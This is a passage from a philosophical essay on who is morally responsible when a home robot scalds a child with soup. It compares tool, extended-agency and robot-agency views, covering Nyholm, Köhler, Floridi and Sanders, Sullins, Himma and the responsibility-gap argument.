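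- *Basic agency* is the pursuit of a goal on the basis of representations of the surroundings. Nyholm takes an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a robot moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
- *Principled agency* also involves following rules about how to pursue the goal, as a footballer does.
- *Supervised and deferential agency* is principled agency under an authority who can stop the agent or take over.
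- *Responsible agency* includes the ability to understand criticism, and to defend one's conduct or change it in response.

A self-driving car has supervised and deferential agency, because it drives to a destination, obeys traffic rules and defers to a driver or to the engineers who monitor and update it. It does not have responsible agency, because it cannot discuss the reasons for what it does. Nyholm compares it to a small child, who can do far more kinds of things but also cannot yet defend its actions with arguments.

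An agent can act individually even under supervision. If a child plays with toys while a parent watches, the child is acting individually, because the game was the child's idea. If the parent tells the child to rake leaves and checks the work, Nyholm says they are acting together, even though the child does most of the raking. He thinks a self-driving car is like the child raking leaves, because the passenger chooses the destination, and designers and lawmakers decide how safely the car must drive.

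To show who is responsible in such a collaboration, Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun, but the robbery is the adult's idea and the adult is responsible. He applies the same reasoning to officers who set a military robot's goals and can stop using it. In his view, unpredictability alone does not create a responsibility gap, because someone who knowingly uses a dangerous machine that behaves at random is responsible for the harm it does. A gap might arise if a military robot appeared on a battlefield out of nowhere, or if people lost control of an advanced robot, but Nyholm does not claim his analysis covers such cases.

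The soup carrier seems to fit the analysis well. It acted on the owner's initiative and under the maker's rules, and an operator could have taken over. But it is hard to say which of these people led the collaboration. Nyholm discusses a similar case, in which a car's owner sets the goal and the company that keeps updating the car determines the means. He leaves open who is most responsible and recommends asking who supervises the machine; who can start it, stop it or take over; whose preferences its driving style follows; who is best placed to observe it; and who understands in broad terms how it works. Ownership and people's roles also matter.

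In the kitchen, these questions have different answers. The operator could take over, and the owner could perhaps have shouted "stop". The robot worked at the pace the maker preferred until the owner changed it with a word. The operator may have had the best view, but only the maker understood the software.

Nyholm also counts different activities as supervision. An operator might stop an arm within a second or two, whereas an engineer who revises the software can change only how the robot moves later. Regular updates are a good reason to hold the maker responsible for how the robot generally behaves, but they gave nobody at the company control over this spill. If the operator had steered the robot all the way from the stove, there would have been little robotic agency to supervise.

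### Köhler's objection

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that current AI systems have supervised agency and agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible in the bank robbery and the car cases, but he denies that people and robots act together. Acting together requires a shared intention, which is why two strangers who happen to walk side by side are not going for a walk together. Philosophers disagree about what a shared intention is, and Köhler argues that the main accounts all pose problems for Nyholm's view. On Margaret Gilbert's account, the partners take on commitments that oblige them to do their parts, and only beings with the capacities of moral agents can have such obligations. John Searle holds that each partner has an intention of the form "we intend", which he regards as a basic biological phenomenon, so machines cannot have one.

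Michael Bratman's account is the most favourable to Nyholm, because it does not exclude machines in principle. On this account, Anna and Ben share an intention to cook dinner if three conditions hold:

1. Anna and Ben each intend that they cook dinner.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both these intentions, and by way of individual plans that fit together.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

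Köhler points out that a passenger in a self-driving car need only intend to use the car to get home, and the car need only intend to drive to an address. Neither has to intend that *they* drive home, so the case need not meet even the first condition of Bratman's account. Scott Shapiro has extended that account to hierarchical groups, in which one member gives orders and the others adapt their plans to them. His extension keeps the first condition, so treating the collaboration as hierarchical does not help.

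Köhler thinks ordinary responsibility for using an instrument is enough, even when the instrument is an agent. People already use animals this way. Someone who trains and sells police dogs must train them well, make sure users can control them and warn buyers of the risks. The police who use the dogs must keep them from harming bystanders. Köhler would apply stricter versions of these norms to robots, because people have more control over robots than over dogs. If a dog and a randomly behaving machine each have a five per cent chance of injuring a bystander, he sees no moral difference between using one and using the other.

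He gives a similar answer to the worry about unpredictability. Sending out an armed robot when nobody can predict what it will do is reckless, but using a reliable robot that might still fail is an ordinary risk. If that risk was low enough and everyone took due care, any resulting harm is an accident.

Köhler is right that supervision does not amount to acting together. The owner wanted the soup on the table and used the robot to get it there, and we can explain this without any intention that the two of them serve dinner. He is less convincing when he predicts that most AI systems of the near future will lack shared intentions. For the purposes of his argument he assumes, as Nyholm does, that a state is an intention if it plays the right causal role. If a home robot agreed to bring the soup while its owner brought the bread, and changed its route when the owner changed theirs, it might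 have a state that plays the role of intending that they serve dinner. Köhler allows for this possibility, but it would not change who is to blame, because the robot would still be in the position of the child in the bank.

The disagreement matters more for how humans divide responsibility among themselves. People who act together can be responsible for one another's contributions, as a getaway driver is for a robbery. If the robot is an instrument, the owner is responsible for giving the order and the maker for the design, each according to the care their role requires. This division seems fairer to an owner who had no say in how fast the robot could move. Treating the robot as an instrument also loses little of practical value because, as Köhler observes, an investigator would ask Nyholm's questions about any instrument.

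The comparison with animals overlooks that a robot's maker can keep changing it after the sale, whereas a breeder does not keep retraining a dog after selling it. Köhler describes separate norms for those who supply an instrument and those who use it, but a maker that updates the robot and also employs its remote operator is both supplier and user. Remote steering may also allow genuine joint action between people. An owner and an operator who plan the dinner service over an intercom could meet all of Bratman's conditions, with the robot as their shared instrument.

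### Extended minds and extended agents

A different approach is to treat the device as part of the agent. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook to record what he needs to remember. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for other people, so his belief about a museum's address is partly in the notebook. Not every notebook would qualify, but Otto relies on his constantly, can easily access its contents, trusts it automatically, and wrote the entries because he had already accepted them. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the last condition is necessary.

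The soup carrier does poorly on these conditions, because its owner does not use it to remember or work anything out and never accepted the rule that links "hurry" to a higher speed. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) separate such robots from devices that perform part of their user's thinking, which they call AI-extenders. One example is a taxi driver so used to a navigation app that she could hardly find her way without it. The app is a non-autonomous part of an autonomous unit, whereas a delivery robot is autonomous by itself and is therefore not an extender. They also distinguish a person extended by a device from a collective of two agents.

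Telakivi and colleagues add that a device may be part of how someone thinks without being part of the agent. Whether it is part of the agent depends on action and control, for example on whether somebody is manipulating the person through it. On this approach, the soup carrier is nobody's extension when it moves by itself. A remotely steered robot is more plausibly an extension, but of the operator, whose hand movements it reproduces, and not of the owner who asked for soup. The operator would then have scalded the child much as if they had been in the kitchen, although a delayed signal or a poor camera image might be an excuse.

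The anthropologist Allan Hanson requires much less for a thing to count as part of an agent. In *Beyond the Skin Bag* (2009), he argues that if an action needs several people and things, together they are the subject that performs it. When a student looks up a book in a library catalogue, the subject includes the database and the computer. A man with a gun is a different subject from the same man without one. Hanson concludes that the whole subject is responsible for the act, since responsibility lies with the subject that performs it.

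Critics object that nobody punishes machines. Hanson answers that punishment becomes an issue only after people have decided who is responsible. He adds that some punishments are best understood as breaking up a harmful combination of person and object, as when a court suspends a drunk driver's licence or a parent takes away a toy that a child refuses to share.

The subject that scalded the child would then include the owner, the robot and the maker's software, as well as the pan and the stove, without which there would have been no hot soup to spill. Hanson (2008), in the earlier article *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, had treated moral responsibility as a species of causal responsibility. Giere (2008), in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, replied that an object is not morally responsible just because it is causally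 necessary. Giere's point is hard to answer, because assigning responsibility to the whole avoids blaming the stove by itself but gives no reason to leave it out. Hanson's example of the licence also counts against this view, since the court acts against the driver, who chose to drink, and nobody thinks the car is guilty.

*Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy* (2010) raises the question of whether extended entities could be responsible in addition to individuals or in place of them. If the entity is responsible in addition to its members, the child's parents can still expect an apology from the owner and compensation from the maker. But if it is responsible in their place, each person involved can say that the entity as a whole caused the burn.

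### One robot, several people

An arm belongs to one person, but the soup carrier serves several people who may want different things. The owner wants the soup served hot. The maker wants a robot that is safe but not so slow that customers return it. The operator, who may be watching other kitchens at the same time, wants to finish the shift without an incident. On most evenings these aims do not conflict and it makes little difference whose extension the robot is, but they did conflict when the owner said "hurry".

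Companies already sell robots that serve more than one party in this way. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot, with first deliveries planned for 2026. The company advertised that NEO would do some chores autonomously. For a chore it did not know, the owner could schedule a session in which a 1X expert guided it remotely, which would also help the robot learn. During such a session, the expert does what the owner wants while working for 1X and helping to improve its product. If the robot is a surrogate, it acts for both the owner and 1X, an arrangement that a lawyer would have to disclose as a conflict of interest.

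A robot could be treated as an extension of whoever controls it at the time. This works well when an operator is steering, but not in the original case, where the owner controlled the robot with one word and the operator had only a power they did not use. A robot could instead be treated as an extension of its owner, but then a change the maker introduced overnight would become part of the owner's agency, even if the owner had never heard of it.

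A better method is to divide the event into its features and ask whose decision could have changed each one. The owner sent the robot to the table, the maker determined how it responded to "hurry", and the operator did not intervene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that a harm can be hard to trace to a particular agent when people and technical components share tasks and affect one another. Dividing the event makes this easier, though the features can interact. In this case, the maker's setting was dangerous only because the owner gave the order.

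Once an investigator has made such a list, calling the robot an extension of someone adds little, since a defender of the tool view could make the same list. The surrogate model is still useful because it gives the maker a reason to decide in advance whose interests the robot will serve. Just as a lawyer can tell a new client what she will refuse to do, the maker can tell buyers that the robot will not speed up near a child, no matter who gives the order.

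Handovers are difficult even for the method of dividing the event. Suppose the robot is already moving too fast when the operator notices the child and takes the controls, one second before the pan tips. The owner's order and the maker's software determined the speed. A rule that attributed the spill to whoever held the controls would make the operator responsible, even though no one else tried to prevent it.

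## Robots as agents in their own right

Some philosophers go further than Johnson or Nyholm and hold that a robot can be the agent of what it does, so that its action is right or wrong regardless of what its owner and maker did. They disagree about what a robot needs to be an agent. Functionalists look only at how it behaves and reacts, while defenders of the standard view also require inner states such as consciousness, which they usually think robots lack. Both sides can still blame the maker for the child's burn, because a harm can result from the actions of more than one agent.

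### The test proposed by Floridi and Sanders

Floridi and Sanders (2004) propose the best-known functional test in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They argue that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which someone describes it, so the question has no answer until the person asking has chosen a level. A level of abstraction is a set of observable features, each with a defined range of possible values. For example, a car's owner might record its anti-theft device and number of previous owners, a mechanic the state of its engine, and an insurer its market value, and all three descriptions can be correct.

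Their test has four steps:

1. Choose a level of abstraction by stating which features the observer will record.
2. Check whether the system is an agent at that level. It must be *interactive*, meaning that it and its surroundings can act on each other. It must be *autonomous*, meaning that it can change its state without a direct outside stimulus. It must also be *adaptable*, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.
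3. Ask whether the agent's actions can cause moral good or evil. If they can, it is a moral agent.
4. Judge the agent by a threshold. A function combines the observed features into a single value, and people set a tolerance for that value. The agent is good if its actions all stay within the tolerance and evil if some action exceeds it.

The second step is needed because an earthquake would count as an agent if the description recorded only effects. "Autonomous" has an even weaker meaning here than in engineering, since a system qualifies if it has at least two states and can switch between them unprompted.

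Floridi and Sanders support the third step with a hospital case. H and W both monitor patients, make decisions unprompted and revise their procedures after successes and failures. H kills a patient and W cures one. One is a human and the other is a machine, but an observer who records only these features cannot tell which is which. They conclude that if the human is a moral agent at this level, the machine must be one too. Johnson and her co-authors reject this kind of reasoning. In an example that *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* takes from their work, a traffic light does the same job as a traffic officer, but the two are not morally the same. The hospital case therefore persuades only someone who already accepts that the recorded features are the ones that matter.

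To set the threshold, engineers could record the speed of the soup pan, *v*, and its distance from the nearest person, *d*. They could define a function *f* that equals *v* when *d* is less than one metre and zero otherwise, with a tolerance of 0.3 metres per second. A robot that passes within a metre of the child at 0.9 metres per second would exceed the tolerance even if no soup spilled. If the engineers instead counted burns per ten thousand servings and tolerated one, the same robot might count as good even after scalding the child.

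Floridi and Sanders use functions of both sorts. They would judge a hospital thermostat by the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being, and an email filter by the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. The threshold can express a moral standard precisely, but people must choose that standard when they set the function and the tolerance.

### Different levels, different results

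Floridi and Sanders use a machine called Menace to show how much depends on the level. The computer scientist Donald Michie built Menace from matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. A bead drawn at random from the box decides the move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads that Menace played. After a draw, the operator doubles them, and after a win, quadruples them. With these adjustments, Menace eventually stops losing.

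Someone who watches one game cannot see Menace learn, so at that level it is not adaptable and therefore not an agent. Over a whole tournament its play visibly improves, and at that level it is an agent. Looking inside the boxes shows that the number of beads determines the odds of each move. Floridi and Sanders conclude that at this more detailed level the rule stays the same and only the contents of the boxes change, so Menace is no longer an agent.

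They apply similar reasoning to thermostats, and their criteria give comparable results for an industrial arm and a home robot:

| System | What the observer records | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital thermostat | Patients' data, room temperature, heating | Yes | No | No | Not an agent |
| Thermostat that revises its own criteria | The same, without its program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moral agent, since it affects patients' health |
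| Industrial arm with a fixed script | Its movements and the parts it handles | Yes | Yes | No | Not an agent |
| Learning home robot | One delivery of soup | Yes | Yes | No | Not an agent |
| Learning home robot | Months of deliveries, without its program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moral agent, since it can scald people |
| Learning home robot | Months of deliveries, its program and its stored data | Yes | Yes | No | Not an agent |

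Observing the industrial arm for longer would not change the result because, as Müller notes, typical industrial robots do not learn. The home robot is a moral agent only to someone who has watched it for months and cannot read its program. This describes the owner but not the maker, so on this theory the owner could be right to call the robot a moral agent and the maker right to deny it.

Critics can object that this makes agency too easy to attribute. If people may choose the level of abstraction, they can get whichever answer suits them, and a maker would help to turn its product into a moral agent by keeping the code secret. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* criticises how Floridi and Sanders use interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses their own method, with the same levels, to bring out differences between computers and human moral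 agents.

Floridi and Sanders deny that all levels of abstraction are equally good. They think that people can compare levels and rank the resulting descriptions by how informative and coherent they are and how well they fit the data. They also address the charge of relativism directly in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004). They consider a level that leaves out the code appropriate for most commercial software, because its users cannot read the code. Another reply is that, at a fine enough level, an observer of a person would see only the mechanical operations of a body, and nobody would be an agent.

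This last reply works against anyone who thinks that exposing a mechanism refutes agency, but it also counts against what Floridi and Sanders say about the open matchboxes. If a neuroscientist who could explain how a child learns should still say that the child learns, an engineer who reads the home robot's stored data should still say that the robot learns. The engineer can check in the code whether a system's experiences change its later behaviour. If adaptability were defined as this kind of change, agency would not depend on the observer's ignorance of how the system works. Some very simple programs would also count as agents, but Floridi and Sanders may not mind, since they already count an email filter that learns its user's preferences.

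Ranking levels by purpose helps too, since someone investigating the burn needs a description that includes whatever could have prevented it.

### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders agree that blaming a machine would be ridiculous, but they separate accountability from responsibility, which usually go together. In their terms, an agent is *accountable* for a morally good or bad outcome if it is the source of that outcome. It is *responsible* only if it also had the right intentional states. This sense of "accountable" is thinner than the ordinary one, in which holding people accountable means expecting an explanation from them, and perhaps amends.

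They give examples of agents that are accountable only in the thin sense. A search-and-rescue dog saves a life, though it treats the search as a game. Parents tell a small child that hitting is wrong long before they hold the child fully responsible. Oedipus tried to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother but did both, so he is the source of the evil but not to blame for it. The soup carrier would be accountable for the burn in the same way, and people could call its movement wrong without deciding whether it has a mind.

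Floridi and Sanders describe three levels of censure for an artificial agent: monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it, or deleting it without a backup. They compare these to the way antivirus software repairs, quarantines or deletes an infected file. They do not consider any of these measures punishment.

The comparison with the river raises a doubt about calling robots moral agents at all. People can raise a river's banks or recall a faulty kettle without calling either one a moral agent, so repair doesn't require the label. Floridi and Sanders would answer that the label helps when nobody can find a responsible individual. Teams write software together, use components from other suppliers and maintain the result for years, and programs interact in ways that no one foresaw. Calling the robot accountable lets people say that something wrong was done even if they haven't yet found a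 culprit, or there is none.

Calling a robot accountable helps in setting norms, because the norm against hurrying past a child with a hot pan can then apply to the robot's own conduct. The label does not excuse anybody, since the robot can be accountable in this sense while its maker is responsible. In everyday speech, however, a company that called its robot "accountable" for a child's burn would probably sound as if it were refusing to pay. Bryson and the others who drafted the EPSRC principles were worried about this kind of evasion.

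### The intentional stance and Sullins's conditions

Floridi and Sanders leave mental states out of their test, whereas the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed an undemanding account of what it takes to have them. People can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, from its design, or by assuming that it will act rationally given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Dennett called the third strategy the intentional stance. A guest who steps aside because the robot "wants to get to the table" is taking this stance. According to Dennett, if the strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in many situations, there is no further fact about whether the system really has beliefs and desires. The intentional stance adds little for a thermostat, because its design already explains everything it does.

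Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on this debate, and a later version of the article recounts Dennett's discussion of HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Dennett thought HAL could have a guilty state of mind, but that moral culpability also requires higher-order intentionality, such as beliefs about one's own beliefs. He did not think any machine of the late 1990s had this, but he saw no reason why a later one could not.

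Sullins, a philosopher at Sonoma State University in California, sets three conditions for a robot to be a moral agent:

- *Autonomy*: no other agent directly controls the robot. This excludes a remotely steered robot, including one that is only temporarily under remote control.
- *Intention*: the robot's behaviour is so complex that observers have to explain it by a disposition or "intention" to do good or harm.
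- *Responsibility*: observers can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to someone else. For example, a care robot might act as if it believed that it had a duty to look after its patients.

Sullins allows that a robot's intentions and beliefs may be merely apparent, arguing that nobody can prove that humans have intentionality in the strongest sense either. Nor does he require a robot to be a person. He compares robots to guide dogs, which people breed and train for a purpose. When a guide dog leads a blind person safely across a road, people praise both the dog and its trainer. Sullins similarly thinks that programmers are partly responsible for what an autonomous robot does, as parents are for a child's moral decisions. He concedes that no robot is as cognitively capable as a guide dog, but thinks that some already have more in common with a guide dog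 than with a hammer.

In the soup case, the robot meets the autonomy condition, but would stop meeting it if the operator took the controls. The other conditions are harder to apply. Explaining the spill does not require supposing that the robot intended harm, and a robot that rushes past a child does not behave as if it had a responsibility to the child. If the conditions applied to a single movement, the robot's carelessness would exempt it from moral judgement. But a careless waiter is still a moral agent, so the conditions make better sense as a test of how the robot behaves over time. If it usually slowed down for children and asked them to move, its failure to do so this time could count as a lapse.

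*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* objects that it is hard to see what holding a robot responsible would mean in practice. The objection is stronger against Sullins than against Floridi and Sanders, because Sullins concludes that robots that meet his conditions have rights as well as responsibilities. Apparent beliefs may be enough for people to call a robot's conduct careless, but rights usually protect a being's interests, and it is unclear why a robot that only appeared to have interests would need that protection.

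Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, raise a different worry about relying on everyday psychology. They point out that people already sometimes mistake a machine for a human, and they expect companies to develop products that mislead users in ways that are harder to detect. Dennett's stance may then be of little help to people trying to work out what they are talking to. A company could make its robot seem more caring by changing its voice, without making it any safer near a child.

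### The comparison with companies

Companies are a useful test case for the view that only human beings can be moral agents. When people say that a bank lied or that an oil company was reckless, they may mean the company itself and not just some employee. Floridi and Sanders count them as agents because organisations interact with others, make internal decisions and change their strategies. The philosopher Christian List develops the comparison between companies and AI systems, both of which can pursue goals and affect people's lives without being human.

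In earlier work on groups, List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge its options, and has the control to choose between them. A company with good procedures can satisfy these conditions even if no single employee made the decision. List tentatively concludes that an AI system could satisfy them too. (Companies also have legal personhood, but legislatures can grant that for convenience.)

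The comparison shows that being human is not obviously necessary for agency, but a company, unlike a robot, contains people. When journalists expose a reckless company, some of its directors may feel ashamed and persuade the others to change course. A critic can therefore say that the company's moral understanding comes from its members. List's supporters would have to reply that agency depends on whether the whole system responds properly to criticism, whatever its parts are made of. A robot that reliably changed its behaviour after a complaint would support their case better than any existing comparison with a company.

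Hakli and Mäkelä's *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* starts from the same analogy between robots and groups but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It draws on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that autonomy depends partly on an agent's history. On this view, someone brainwashed overnight into new values may reason as well as before but does not act on those values autonomously. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even a robot with all the capacities usually required for moral agency might lack autonomy, and therefore responsibility, because engineers produced it.

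The argument is especially strong for a robot whose maker can replace its priorities in a monthly update, because this resembles brainwashing more than upbringing. The argument is weaker for a robot that engineers designed but whose priorities later developed through experience, because humans don't choose their starting points either.

### Free choice, moral understanding and consciousness

The philosopher Kenneth Himma gives the fullest statement of the standard account. Under his definition, quoted in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), an agent must be able to have intentional mental states that can lead to action. A moral agent must also be able to make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in paradigm cases. On this account, dogs are agents but not moral agents, and trees are neither.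 Himma's list overlaps with Johnson's five conditions for action, but he puts more weight on moral understanding.

Himma, in *Artificial agency consciousness and the criteria for moral agency*, illustrates free choice with a case in which A injects B with a drug that makes B uncontrollably angry. B does not freely choose what he does next, because something other than B directly caused it. To know right from wrong, an agent needs concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and must grasp basic principles such as the one against intentionally hurting people. It must also recognise which facts make a rule relevant and apply the rule correctly in clear cases. A robot carrying a hot pan of soup would have to notice a nearby child, see why the child's presence matters, and conclude that it should wait.

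None of these abilities explicitly involves consciousness, but Himma thinks they all presuppose it. He argues that it is rational to praise or censure only beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. This is plausible as a claim about blame, and it supports a conclusion about moral agency because Himma defines a moral agent as one that is accountable, by which he means morally responsible. Floridi and Sanders reject that definition, so the dispute is partly about what "moral agent" means. Both sides can agree that the soup carrier did something wrong in the thin sense and that scolding it would be pointless.

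Researchers disagree more deeply about free choice. The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord argues that robots will never have a will of their own because they can do only what their programs make them do. Sullins describes Bringsjord's experiment with a robot called PERI, whose program determines whether it holds a globe, representing a good act, or drops it, representing a bad one. If programmers added a random factor, PERI might surprise them, but chance would decide rather than PERI. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry shape human choices too, so Bringsjord's standard might exclude all humans too. Floridi and Sanders think it is enough that an adaptable system could have acted differently had it chosen differently.

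Sullins's reply shows that having outside causes cannot disqualify robots as agents, but it leaves open whether PERI chooses at all. PERI carries out one of two instructions without weighing anything. A robot that compared the risk to the child with the owner's impatience would at least do something resembling choosing.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that algorithms are like moral zombies, because they may do what a moral agent does but feel nothing. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being but has no experiences. Véliz thinks nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having experienced pain. An algorithm can hold a list of values weighted by importance, but a being that does not feel cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. The soup carrier might assign a very large penalty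 to scalding a child without understanding what is bad about a burn.

One reply is that people can understand harms they have never suffered. A person born unable to feel physical pain can know that it is wrong to burn someone. Véliz could answer that this person has felt fear, grief or disappointment and can reason from those, whereas a robot has no such feelings to reason from. The reply therefore shows only that moral understanding does not require experience of every harm.

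The philosopher Jen Semler argues that moral agency does not require consciousness. According to MINT Lab's summary of her article *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, she holds that action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding are all possible without it. Her challenge is more direct than that of Floridi and Sanders, because she retains strict conditions much like Himma's and denies that they presuppose experience, while Floridi and Sanders replace the conditions with easier ones. A machine that feels nothing could understand why burns are bad if such understanding consists in being able to explain it, recognise new cases and act accordingly, but not if it also requires knowing what pain is like. Neither side has an uncontroversial definition of understanding that would settle this.

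"Consciousness" is also ambiguous in these arguments. Rousse, in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, distinguishes experiential awareness from reflective self-consciousness. A reflectively self-conscious subject has a unified standpoint from which it takes a stand on how things are, evaluates that stand by norms of truth and value, and revises it in light of reasons. Véliz's argument is about feeling, so it requires experiential awareness. Himma's requirement that an agent deliberate seems closer to reflective self-consciousness, while his remarks about shame seem to require both. Evidence that a robot could revise its judgements for good reasons would therefore bear more on Himma's argument than on Véliz's.

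### Robots controlled by large AI models

Many newer robots use large AI models, trained on text, images and recorded movements, to interpret instructions and select actions. A home robot of this kind is interactive. It is also autonomous in the sense that Sullins and the engineers use, unless an operator is steering it.

It is less clear whether the robot is adaptable. Under Floridi and Sanders's definition, the agent's own interactions must change its rules. The robot can use something it heard a minute ago, and it may store notes about the household, but its underlying model typically changes only when the maker installs a new version. These updates can look like continuous learning to the owner. An update might meet the definition if it drew on this robot's own spills, but it would not if it were based entirely on laboratory tests.

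These models have made the intentional stance more useful. Engineers often cannot trace how a large model arrived at a particular movement, so "it was trying to get to the table quickly" may be the best available explanation. This gives some support to Sullins's intention condition, though he requires a disposition to do good or harm, which is more than a disposition to deliver soup. A model can also produce sentences about its own beliefs, which someone applying Dennett's higher-order condition might look for, but it is disputed whether such sentences report anything about the states that control the robot.

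Machines seem much closer to meeting the rule-following part of Himma's account than they did when he wrote. Large models can usually explain why it is dangerous to rush past a child with hot soup, and can apply the same principle to a kettle or an iron. A robot must also apply the principle when it moves, and one that could recite the rule but still sped up near the child would not be following it. A fair test would therefore examine the robot's movements in unfamiliar situations as well as its answers to questions. A model may also write out reasons for and against an action before the robot moves. Functionalists could count that as deliberation if changing the reasons reliably changed the action. Himma could still object that no conscious subject is considering the reasons.

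Semler's conditions divide in a similar way. Existing robots act, at least on any functional account of action, and their models use moral concepts competently in language. How responsive they are to moral reasons is a matter of degree, and engineers can test it. Whether robots have moral understanding remains disputed even when they perform well, and whether they have free choice or consciousness is also disputed.

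Symons and Abumusab recommend that ethicists stop looking for a single threshold between agents and non-agents. They argue that agency has several dimensions and comes in degrees, and that some AI systems are social agents, which respond to social norms and affect human relationships without having the capacities or moral standing of an adult. This view suits robots with uneven abilities, such as one that can state a rule better than most people but carries soup less well than a careful ten-year-old. An owner would learn more from a profile of the robot's abilities than from the word "agent", but the profile would not by itself determine how people should treat a robot that scored highly on some dimensions and poorly on others.

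### Asking which practices should include robots

The philosophers Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe think that the debate about artificial moral agency is conceptually confused, of little practical use, and too focused on the opposition between the standard and functionalist views. They propose asking how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, rather than what machines are.

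Engineers already work on machines with ethical theories built in, without having settled whether such machines are moral agents. Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed 49 papers describing these machines and called them "ethical machines" because the term "moral agent" is so contested.

In the home, the relevant practices include giving orders, demanding explanations, blaming, forgiving and entrusting someone with a child. People could include a robot in some of these and exclude it from others. They might sensibly require the soup-carrying robot to explain why it sped up, because an accurate explanation would help to prevent another burn. They might also sensibly let it refuse a dangerous order. But accepting its apology in place of one from the maker would be a bad idea, because the child's parents would lose something they were owed, without any loss to the robot.

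A defender of the standard account can object that these decisions still depend on what robots are. If blame is meant to make a wrongdoer feel remorse, people need to know whether a robot can feel remorse before they decide whether to blame it. Behdadi and Munthe's proposal keeps such questions but limits them to the features that matter for a particular practice. For example, parents deciding whether to leave a robot alone with a toddler need to know how reliably it notices danger and whether someone can stop it, but they don't need a theory of free will.

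## Who answers when a robot does harm

If the owner in the soup case had known the robot spilled things when it hurried, nearly everyone would blame the owner, whichever view of robots they held. The choice between the tool, extension and agent views matters more when everybody took ordinary care and the robot still did something none of them expected. Since 2004, several philosophers have argued that machines that learn will make such cases common, and that nobody will be to blame for some of the harm.

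### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the traditional practice of holding a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. This suits a machine whose manufacturer fixed its rules at the factory. But a learning machine can change its rules while running, and Matthias argues that its manufacturer then cannot predict its behaviour even in principle. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, recalls one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns to shorten waiting times. The manufacturer might prove that the system will eventually approach the best behaviour, and still be unable to predict or control what a lift will do in a given situation. Matthias thinks that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional concepts of responsibility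 cannot bridge.

Sparrow's central case in *Killer Robots* (2007) is an autonomous robotic aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. If a human pilot had done this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow argues that it could not fairly hold the designers, the commanding officer or the machine responsible. Oimann and Tollon (2025) explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that, for Sparrow, such a machine is competent enough to excuse its developers and commanders but not competent enough to be responsible itself. Sparrow believes that a just war requires someone to be answerable for the killing, so he concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons.

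The argument has a simple structure:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning robot causes harm by doing something that nobody specifically programmed, no human had enough control and foresight.
3. It is not fair to blame the robot, because it lacks the capacities that blame requires.
4. There is therefore nobody whom it is fair to blame.

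Step 2 depends on what people must be able to foresee. Nobody at the soup robot's maker could have predicted that the pan would tip at that spot on that evening, but the engineers could easily have predicted that a robot that speeds up with hot soup will sometimes spill it on someone. If being able to foresee the kind of harm is enough, step 2 is false in the soup case. The argument is more convincing for a harm that nobody had imagined, such as a fire that spreads because a robot has learned to silence a noisy smoke alarm.

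### What the three classifications reject

Defenders of the tool view reject step 2. Bryson argues that the people who decide whether to build a robot and how to train it have enough control, because nothing forces them to sell a machine they cannot keep within safe limits. Those who see robots as extensions of human agency usually reject the same step for other reasons. Nyholm points to the people who can stop or update the machine, and Köhler points to the care people owe when they use any risky instrument.

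Few of those who see robots as agents reject step 3. Sullins would, for a robot that met his conditions, but Floridi and Sanders call a robot accountable without blaming it, and Himma reserves blame for conscious beings. Most versions of the agent view therefore allow people to call the robot's movement wrong, but if every human took due care, the child's parents still have nobody to blame.

De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, doubts that Nyholm's questions about supervision and control settle who is responsible for a harm, since the answers can point to different people. A self-driving car may take part in two collaborations, one with the driver who chooses the destination and one with the programmers who determine the route. Since the driver and the programmers are not working together, neither is responsible for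 the other's contribution. De Jong concludes that it can remain unclear how to divide responsibility even when everyone involved is known.

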